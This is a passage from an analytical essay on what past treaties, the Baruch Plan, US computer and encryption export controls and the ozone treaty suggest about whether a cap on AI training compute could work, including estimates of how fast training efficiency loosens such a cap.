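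A result near zero can also mean that there has been too little research. In the summary for policymakers of *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman concede that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". The 82 studies cover treaties that researchers found interesting and could get data on, so these treaties are not a random sample of the 250,000.

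The pooled studies may also be biased because governments choose which treaties to join. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child has the worst results, with studies linking it to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. If so, some of the apparent harm may be due to the kind of government that signed, not the treaty. Trade treaties may look more effective than they are, because governments that already plan to open their markets have the most reason to join.

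The finding on enforcement is open to the same doubt, since governments accept penalties most readily in treaties they expect to keep. However, the team planned its comparisons by enforcement and policy field in advance, in the review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so the finding is less likely to be a chance result of trying many comparisons. But the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, which is very different from fining a country or expelling it.

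Pooling also mixes easy problems with hard ones. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, explains that some analysts call a problem "benign" when the countries involved want the same thing, and more "malign" the further apart their aims are. Some describe ozone as benign for the European Community, but in 1986 European producers accepted a limit only if it left them room to grow. The problem may look benign now because it was later solved.

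Finally, a treaty can fail even if the measures in it work. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* draws this distinction for tobacco. A cigarette tax may reduce smoking wherever a government adopts it, even if a treaty recommending such taxes changes nothing because it leads no government to adopt one. The pooled results are evidence about treaties, and provide little evidence about whether a production cap or a reporting duty works once a government imposes it.

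Bayes' rule shows how to weigh such a base rate against the evidence on ozone. Suppose one environmental treaty in five makes a large difference. This number is invented, because Hoffman and colleagues report average effects, not the share of treaties that succeed. The odds that the Montreal Protocol made a large difference are then 1 to 4 before considering the evidence. Suppose also that the evidence, such as the surge in research on CFC substitutes, is eight times as probable if the treaty made a large difference as if it did not. The odds then become 8 to 4, a probability of 67%.

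But the protocol also enforced its terms by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. If half of all treaties with enforcement make a large difference, the odds that this one did start at 1 to 1 and end at 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore agree on everything that happened to CFCs and still disagree about the protocol's effect, because one compares it with environmental treaties and the other with treaties that have enforcement. A treaty that nobody has signed yet has no case evidence to correct a badly chosen comparison.

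### How writers on AI choose their cases

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most prominent example of using historical cases in American AI policy. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. The report draws its main lessons from the early internet, tobacco and energy.

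The internet's designers built its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained afterward because they were already built into the network. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act before a design becomes fixed. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on them, and energy companies did much the same with global warming. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these two cases that companies should disclose what they know about risks and that outsiders should check it.

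In all three cases, something went wrong and the favoured remedy was missing. To learn whether disclosure prevents harm, one would also need to study industries that disclosed their risks early, including any that did great harm anyway, and industries that kept quiet without bad results. The report says it focused on critical junctures where regulation could have changed the outcome. Whether regulation could have done so is the right question, but the report mostly asserts the answer. For example, it says that independent assessment could have led to better climate policy. Yet by its own account the companies' findings matched independent academic projections, so governments could already have learned much of this from scientists. The internet case is incomplete too, because the early design choices also enabled the network's enormous benefits, and nobody knows how many of these a more secure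 design would have prevented.

The report partly makes up for this with three short examples of successful regulation: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. The government estimates that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year over four decades, and cars still served their purpose. These cases support the lesson that an industry can thrive under regulation, but they do not test the lesson about disclosure.

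Bommasani and colleagues state several limits. They do not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They note that a state can regulate pesticides or buildings within its borders more easily than computing, and that people cannot protect themselves from AI's effects on society as they can from car crashes by wearing a seat belt. They also treat transparency as insufficient on its own, which fits the tobacco case. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and two years later the first federal rule required a mild one-sentence warning on each packet.

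Other collections start from restraint. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing. Because the project deliberately selects cases by their outcome, it can show that people sometimes resist large incentives, but not how often.

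AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the first three cases. Geoengineering could cool the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but scientists and activists have effectively prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have raised the cost of building nuclear plants in the United States about tenfold. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulation supports them.

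AI Impacts itself raises the biggest doubt about these cases, which is whether anyone had much incentive to pursue the technologies. Most of the gains would have gone to the public. A drug company that delivered a vaccine a month earlier might have earned little extra, in which case its restraint doesn't show whether norms can outweigh the profit motive. AI companies clearly expect to profit. Comparing nuclear power across countries is more useful, because France and Italy had access to the same technology and Italy banned it. However, the two countries differ in many ways besides their attitudes to nuclear power, and those differences could also help explain the ban.

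Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has compiled a much longer list of candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. The list includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network and a bomb that Edward Teller wanted to make 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that such a list probably understates how common restraint is, because people remember failures of arms control more easily than weapons that nobody built.

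The main objection is that some of these technologies were uncompetitive. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s partly to the image of petrol cars as more masculine. One critic thinks weak batteries are a much more likely cause, noting that battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If the critic is right, the electric car is not an example of restraint, because buyers gave up nothing they wanted. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate and that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive.

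This is a good objection, but restraint can also cause poor performance. AI Impacts describes how nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to slow construction and, with it, the learning that had lowered costs. Someone who looked only at today's prices would conclude that nuclear power lost to other energy sources because it cost more. To tell which explanation fits the electric car, one would need to know what buyers and investors expected of batteries when they turned away from it, and whether a better battery would have changed their minds.

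Of the cases on Maas's list, nuclear weapons programmes support the most definite conclusion. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and most of those states gave up. Because the count includes programmes that went ahead, it gives the share of states that gave up, which a list of only abandoned projects could not. The true share may be higher, since a government that considered the bomb briefly and in secret may have left no record. The count does not show how many states gave up because of a treaty.

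## What failed controls can show

People who doubt that governments can limit AI often cite past controls that failed in very different ways. In 1946 governments negotiated over international control of atomic energy but never adopted it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, but had to keep raising the speed threshold as ordinary computers caught up. It also restricted exports of strong encryption for decades, then dropped most of the rules in 2000.

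Failed controls support different conclusions depending on how they failed. A control that nobody adopted can help explain why states could not agree, but not how well it would have worked. A control that technology overtook can show how long a limit of that design lasts. A government may repeal a control because it stopped working, or because people would no longer accept the burdens it imposed, even though it worked. A control that eventually failed may still have been worth having if it delayed something dangerous for a few years.

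Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, defines failure more narrowly: someone must breach existing controls, and the result must be widely considered harmful. That would exclude the atomic case, where there were no controls to breach, and much of the computer case, where the government legalised the sales. The broader meaning is more useful here because people who cite failures rarely distinguish between the two meanings. These three cases were chosen because controls failed, so they cannot show how often controls fail.

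### A plan that nobody adopted

Early in 1946 the US State Department asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. The consultants assumed that inspecting national facilities would not be enough. Their proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan, would have given a UN authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, along with every uranium mine and refinery. The Baruch Plan took its UN monopoly from this proposal. The authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed. The United States would have handed over its bombs at the end of the process.

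Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a changed version to the UN on 14 June 1946 (Williams 2005). Baruch removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and left most mining to private firms. His version also required the Soviet Union to open its resources to a survey as a first step. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing bombs within three months, and keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it.

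*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives several explanations for the failure. Under the proposed order of steps, the United States would have learned what uranium the Soviet Union had while keeping its own bombs, and could then have walked away. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown a potential attacker where the Soviet facilities were. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them diplomatic power. Stalin was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945.

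Poor policymaking is another explanation. Truman chose Baruch largely to please Congress, and Baruch made the veto the main issue. Critics at the time considered the veto irrelevant, because other countries could go to war against a country that broke the treaty with or without the Security Council's permission.

Stalin's commitment to building the bomb is the strongest evidence against the idea that a fairer draft would have succeeded, because it came ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. This evidence is limited because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides.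 If they are right, the case gives little support to any single piece of advice, such as reducing secrecy or choosing a better negotiator, because fixing one problem would have left the others.

The plan's flaws are evidence about whether international control would have worked, but its rejection is not. The Oppenheimer group wanted to supply countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon, which is not physically possible. That flaw and the problem with inspections would have remained even if every country had signed.

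A proposed control that never took effect could have delayed an arms race only if the negotiations slowed at least one side down. Evidence of that would be a reactor or bomb test that one side postponed because of the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the American and Soviet nuclear programmes both continued unhindered. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

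The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on nuclear controls in 1946, but they signed limits on nuclear arms in Moscow in 1972. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study published soon afterwards, expressed the hope that understanding the earlier failure would help American negotiators in the next round.

### A speed limit for exported computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US control on high-performance computers, which required a government licence to export machines above a certain speed. The limit applied to how fast a machine could calculate, a rate like FLOPS, not to the total amount of calculation done with it. Officials worried most about nuclear weapons design and codebreaking. Today's US export controls on AI chips also use performance limits.

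During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept supercomputers from the Soviet bloc through a joint committee called CoCom. From 1984, the United States and Japan, the two main producers, also coordinated their sales to other countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) describes these early controls as fairly simple, because the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of them.

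By the 1990s regulators measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters used a formula to calculate what the hardware could do in principle, though a real program might run much more slowly.

From 1996 the limit depended on where the buyer was. Exporters needed no licence to sell to Western Europe or Japan, and could sell practically nothing to countries such as Iran and North Korea. About 50 countries that the government considered risky, including China, Russia, India and Israel, fell between these groups. In 1996 civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers could get up to 2,000. The government merged the two limits in August 2000.

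| Date | Speed above which civilian buyers in China or Russia needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Some of these dates are for announcements of changes that took effect weeks or months later. The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. That works out to a doubling about every ten months.

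### Why the limit kept rising

The 1996 increase relied heavily on a study that the government had commissioned from Stanford University. That study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), argued that the controls made sense only if some important military problem required a fast computer, a hostile country had the skill to work on that problem, and the computers had features that made them possible to control.

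They derived a range for the limit from these conditions. The bottom was the speed of the fastest machine that nobody could stop from spreading, because it was small and sold in large numbers through many dealers. The top was the speed required by the least demanding military task that such a machine could not handle. A limit below the range would be futile, and a limit above it would let through machines fast enough for that task.

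In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of military research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and that a group of operational tasks, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, needed at least about 10,000. But they expected the bottom of the range to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, uncontrollable machines would soon be fast enough for some tasks in both groups, and only more demanding tasks could justify keeping a limit.

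The lower limit rose mainly because ordinary chips got faster. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the government expected computers with eight newer processors to reach 26,000 by early 2001. It set the limit just above that, at 28,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the level that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

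Buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Raising the limit to 70,000 would not have solved the problem, since a buyer who wanted more speed could add more computers.

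A cluster was still not a full substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. In October 2001 the Defense Department also concluded that a cluster was not comparable in capability to a single fast machine.

Foreign supply is a weaker explanation for the increases, at least up to 1998. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that subsidiaries of American firms dominated the market abroad and had to follow American rules. Two of the three Japanese competitors said they had sold nothing to the risky countries, and the third gave no usable figures. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls. GAO concluded that the risky countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign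 makers without restrictions. It also criticised the Stanford study for calling machines uncontrollable without estimating what it would cost to control them.

The last increase in the limit, to 190,000 MTOPS, came before the technology that was supposed to justify it. Industry representatives had told officials that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. When GAO checked that May, only one of the ten companies on the government's list was making such a machine. Demand was also small. In 2001 exporters applied for 16 licences to sell computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15. Technology did undermine the controls, but the government based this increase on an unchecked forecast from firms that wanted the limit raised.

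Officials paid much less attention to what they were giving up. The law required the president to tell Congress about all the potential military uses of the computers that each increase in the limit would release from controls. The report for the August 2000 increase covered 22 military applications, although an earlier government-funded study had listed 172 that ran on machines up to the new limit. Defense Department officials told GAO that the 2002 limit reflected the market and what the administration believed it could control, not military uses.

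### A new unit of measurement

By 2000, officials and industry considered MTOPS outdated. The figure depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. It also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips performed for multimedia, so it overstated those chips' capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

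In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that licenses exports, replaced its measure of computer performance. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced "adjusted peak performance", which is based on the number of 64-bit floating-point operations a machine can perform per second. The formula multiplies that number by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops (one teraflop is a trillion operations per second).

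The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A vector machine therefore needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and other machines only above 2.5 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.3). The government wanted to keep controlling rare, specially built computers and stop regulating common ones. It chose this limit partly because China already had clusters built from ordinary parts among the world's 500 fastest computers.

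The new unit measured scientific computing better, but the limit still rose. The countries that coordinate these controls agreed to raise it in 2009, according to an American rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### Whether the computer controls bought time

An export limit on computer speed that keeps rising has not necessarily failed. Suppose the best computers double in speed every 18 months and the limit stays at one-eighth of their speed. A country that can buy only machines below the limit is always three doublings, or four and a half years, behind. But the limit preserves only a relative lead. If designing a certain weapon requires a fixed computing speed, the limit will eventually pass that speed, and the control will no longer delay the weapon.

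The United States seems to have raised its export limits on computers too far to keep useful machines from Chinese nuclear weapons designers. In 2001 the US National Nuclear Security Administration concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) or more would be of significant use to those designers. An increase announced in 1999 had already raised the limit for civilian buyers in China above that figure. Military buyers faced a lower limit until 2000, but the distinction between civilian and military buyers was hard to enforce.

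The controls may have caused a longer delay during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues knew of few cases in which hostile countries had secretly acquired and used Western supercomputers. McLoughlin and Fergusson treat the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology, revealed after the bloc collapsed, as a sign of CoCom's effect. But Communist rule is a confounder, because it led the West to impose the controls and its central planning might have held back Soviet computing even without them.

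Smuggling in the 1990s is better evidence that the controls withheld something valuable. After the United States refused to license computers for nuclear-related purposes, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained IBM machines (16 by McLoughlin and Fergusson's count, 17 by GAO's). An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine, and after two years of negotiations Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial computing centre. The laboratory would have had little reason to evade the rules if it could easily have bought equally good computers elsewhere. But it did get the computers, so the controls probably delayed it only briefly.

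Measuring the delay properly requires knowing when a weapons programme obtained computers of a given speed, when it would have obtained them without the controls, and what difference the computers made to its work. The US government did not collect this information systematically. For *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) asked national security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which purposes, and received few answers. Inspectors who visited exported computers could confirm where a machine was, but not how its owner used it. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 visits, which GAO attributed to the Chinese government's control over the schedule.

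Enforcement was clearly weak. After the 1996 changes, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military, sometimes without information that only the government had. Licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. But perfect enforcement would not have stopped anyone from building a cluster, because the parts did not need a licence. The design was at fault, since a limit on each machine does not restrict the combined speed of many. Experts proposed alternatives, such as counting processors or measuring the connections between them. The Bureau of Industry and Security objected that these were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

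Whether the idea of controlling computers was at fault depends on the type of computer. Controls could not work on machines that factories produced by the thousand and dealers sold everywhere. For the most powerful computers, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in 1998 that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

### Encryption controls that the government gave up

The United States classified encryption as a munition in 1954, so exporting it without permission was a crime. Its main users then were armies and governments. Banks later needed it for wire transfers, and academics published powerful new methods in the 1970s. In the 1990s, internet shops needed it to protect customers' card numbers.

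Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and longer keys are harder to guess. For much of the 1990s, American firms could generally export mass-market software only with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer that tested a million a second would try them all in 13 days. The same firms could sell software with 128-bit keys in the United States, and the same computer would take about 10²⁵ years to try every 128-bit key.

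The restrictions weakened in stages. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let the police read messages with a court order. Technology companies and civil liberties groups objected, and the administration had abandoned it by 1996. That year it also moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the ordinary rules for products with both civilian and military uses. In January 2000 it dropped most of the restrictions on retail and open-source software.

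The controls had stopped working because anyone could copy the software, but that does not explain why the government relaxed them when it did. PGP had been available abroad for almost nine years by then, and the government had kept the restrictions in place.

Court rulings fit the dates better. The government had told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he would need an arms exporter's licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal court ruled that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, and the White House announced the new policy that September. But the ruling concerned source code, and the new policy also covered finished commercial products. The law professor Peter Junger won a similar appeal in April 2000, too late to have caused the change.

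Commercial pressure explains more of what happened. Online trade was growing quickly in the late 1990s, and American firms complained that they were losing foreign customers because they were selling them weaker products. That pressure fits both the timing and the decision to lift controls on retail software. The courts probably made it harder to keep restricting source code. Intelligence agencies may also have cared less about the controls because they had found other ways to read foreign messages, but the evidence needed to test this would be secret.

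Foreign governments and criminals who wanted strong encryption could get PGP, so the export controls can have delayed them very little after 1991. The controls probably did delay the use of strong encryption by ordinary customers abroad, who relied on whatever came with their software. One could test this by comparing the key lengths that foreign and American websites used before and after 2000. If the foreign sites had weaker keys and then quickly caught up, the controls had probably held them back. The weakness also outlasted the rules, as researchers found in 2015 that many web servers still accepted the short export keys and that an attacker could force a connection to use them.

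Stricter enforcement could not have made these controls work. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years without bringing charges, but even a conviction would not have recalled the copies of PGP already in circulation. By the 1990s the policy itself was flawed, because foreign programmers could write their own encryption software from methods that academics had already published.

Vermeer finds that intangible things such as software are far harder to govern than physical ones, and advises caution about applying the encryption model to AI. The computer controls, which are not among Vermeer's four cases, show that physical goods can also be hard to govern. Regulators could count and inspect computers, but lost control of them as the machines became cheap and common and buyers learned to combine them.

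## When a lesson carries over to training compute

AI chips could become common and hard to track, as those computers did, or stay scarce and easy to count, like the CFCs and uranium that governments managed to control. Predicting which will happen is a problem of transfer, which means applying a causal finding from one setting to another.

### What a lever needs around it

In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright sets two requirements for a policy to carry over to a new setting. The policy must be able to play the same causal role there as in the old setting. The new setting must also contain every support factor, meaning every condition required for the policy to have its effect.

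Which support factors a lever needs depends on how it works. Hardie (2012), who wrote a guide to evidence-based policy with Cartwright, gives the example of security cameras. If cameras cut crime by leading to arrests, there must be enough police nearby to make the arrests. If they work by deterrence, it may not matter whether a court would accept the footage. A town that knows only that cameras cut crime elsewhere can't tell which of these conditions to check.

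Compute is only a proxy for danger, so a cap on training compute works only if developers can't build an equally dangerous model with less of it. The ozone treaty didn't depend on a condition like this because CFCs damage the ozone layer directly. Its success is therefore no evidence that AI meets the condition.

### Reweighting an old result

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) put this kind of reasoning into mathematics in *External Validity*. They complain that researchers list "threats" to the wider use of a finding but rarely state "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which it would carry over. Listing threats is safer for a writer because it looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites attack. Much of the argument over AI and nuclear weapons consists of such lists.

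Their method starts with a diagram of what causes what, on which the researcher marks every point where the two settings differ. Rules of algebra then show whether the old findings and observations of the new setting are enough to calculate the effect there. In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common each type of case is, and the result is this transport formula:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every type z

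Here do(x) means that someone imposes policy x, y is the outcome, and the asterisk marks the new setting. The formula multiplies the policy's effect on each type in the old setting by how common that type is in the new one, then adds up the results.

Suppose a cap succeeds in 80% of industries that have a substitute for the capped product and in 20% of those that don't. If 90% of industries in the old setting have a substitute, caps there succeed 74% of the time (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20). If only 10% have one in the new setting, the formula predicts a success rate of 26% (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20). Applying the 74% rate to the new setting would overestimate the cap's chances almost threefold.

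The formula assumes that a cap works equally well for a given type in both settings, and it depends on choosing the right types. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a case where two populations have the same mix of ages, but a measured trait depends on age differently in each. Suppose a drug works better in the young, and two cities have the same mix of ages, but people in one dye their grey hair more often. The drug's average effect is the same in both cities, so reweighting by hair colour would introduce an error. Some differences between AI and earlier technologies may likewise have no effect on how well a cap works.

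Suppose the new setting also has a third type of industry, whose product becomes more dangerous per unit every year, and the old setting had none. The formula requires the success rate of caps on that type, which the old data don't include. If the third type makes up 60% of the new setting and the other two make up 20% each, the known types contribute 20 percentage points (0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 20) and the third adds between 0 and 60, so the overall success rate lies between 20% and 80%. If every industry in the new setting is of the third type, the range is 0% to 100%, and further research on the old setting will not narrow it.

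A cap on training compute is a single case, so the formula can help only if an earlier control covered the same type of thing.

### Finding the closest precedent

Vermeer, writing for the policy research organisation RAND, compares four technologies on traits that affect how governments can control them:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
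| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Decreasing | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column describes genetic engineering in the 1970s. Leading scientists had paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Later attempts at self-restraint went less well. In 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first babies from edited embryos, against Chinese rules and public warnings from other scientists. Vermeer explains that the first dispute involved a small community and mostly technical safety questions, while the second involved ethics and far more people.

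Vermeer derives a rule for AI from the comparison. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets, governments should borrow from nuclear controls. If the risks are minimal, governments can leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as with the internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, governments should be wary of encryption-style controls and try to build agreement among researchers, as at Asilomar.

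The rule is sensible, but four yes-or-no traits allow sixteen combinations, and Vermeer's four technologies cover only four of them. The table doesn't show that these traits, rather than others, decided how the controls turned out. Vermeer seems aware of this, and quotes Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

Vermeer warns that regulators may lose effective control of the hardware if people can eventually create dangerous models on general-purpose computers. A compute cap that at first resembled nuclear controls might then become more like encryption controls.

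Sastry and colleagues develop the nuclear comparison furthest. Miners and processors turn uranium ore into yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which data centres use to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors can watch them. The comparison is inexact, because a chip does the processing and so is more like a centrifuge than uranium. Nuclear regulators keep records of who holds material and where it goes, and Sastry and colleagues suggest doing the same for chips. Chips have one advantage for regulators, since some steps in making them depend on a single company, while each item on one international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

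The comparison has two serious weaknesses. First, chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they detect uranium, and inspectors lose a physical check on what they are told. Second, a finished model can be copied, and anyone who obtains its weights can skip the training, whereas knowing how a bomb works is often not enough to build one. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of the leading models within a year.

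Sastry and colleagues also partly credit nuclear controls for the absence of nuclear terrorism. This is plausible, but as hard to establish as the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Three materials compared

These are the features that helped make past controls work, or that made them harder to agree on:

| Feature | CFCs | Fissile material | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from a given quantity | Fixed by chemistry | Roughly fixed by physics | Grows as methods improve |
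| Substitutes | Safer chemicals | Other fuels for electricity, none for bombs | Efficient methods that are just as dangerous |
| Producers | A few large chemical firms | Few countries enrich uranium | One firm at some steps in making chips |
| Detection by outsiders | Air samples, with delay | Radiation, inspections, satellites | Easy for large sites, hard for small ones |
| Cost of restraint | Low once substitutes existed | Moderate, since countries could keep nuclear power | Probably high |
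| Military value | Little | Very high | High |
| Agreement on the danger | Strong by 1988 | Strong after 1945 | Disputed |

Compute compares most favourably with past cases on the number of producers. Its military value is closer to that of uranium than to that of CFCs, which affects whether states would accept inspections. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that states might stockpile chips ahead of a ban and refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, whereas nobody had a comparable reason to hide a factory that made refrigerators with CFCs.

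Restraint is less burdensome if it starts before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Under the plan that Barnett considers, people could keep using existing models, so countries would give up only the benefits of future ones. Once such a dangerous model exists, regulators would also have to monitor every cluster able to run it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it may take only a few.

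Vermeer wrote in 2024 that descriptions of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear war plans, and that nothing like the images of Hiroshima had fixed the danger in people's minds. A 2023 call for a pause in AI development failed, and even many of its signatories ignored it. Agreement could still form quickly after a disaster, as it did on ozone after the discovery of the Antarctic hole.

The danger from a given quantity is the sharpest difference, because it weakens some of the others over time.

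### A limit that loosens by itself

A kilogram of CFC-11 destroys the same amount of ozone whichever year a factory made it, so the ozone treaty could give the chemical a fixed weight. The capability that developers can get from each FLOP of training keeps growing. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take a tenth of that in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). By then, a cap that stays at 10²⁶ FLOP will allow models that would take 10²⁷ today.

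Nobody knows the actual rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study, but newer estimates range more widely.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used records from a public competition in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible. With data and model size held constant, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. Better data would raise this to about 2.2. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, but relies most on the compute needed to run a model, which a training cap does not limit.

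Higher estimates come from comparing released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines test scores, training compute and release dates, and estimates 6 times a year, with results from 1 to 50 across three families of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece that surveys such studies, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher looks only at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and gets 16 or 60 depending on how the levels are averaged.

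| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models on fixed data | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| Tadepalli, mostly running models | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year |
| Scher, cheapest model at each level | 16× to 60× | 10 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method known as distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation makes catching up appear to take very little compute, but someone has to train the larger model first. The high estimates are therefore more relevant to how quickly small developers could copy existing models. If a cap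 on training compute held, nobody could train a model above the cap for others to copy, and the lower estimates would probably be a better guide to how soon a new capability appeared below the cap.

Scores on standard tests may also exaggerate progress, because developers tune models to do well on them. Even so, at the slowest rate in the table, a cap would loosen tenfold within five years.

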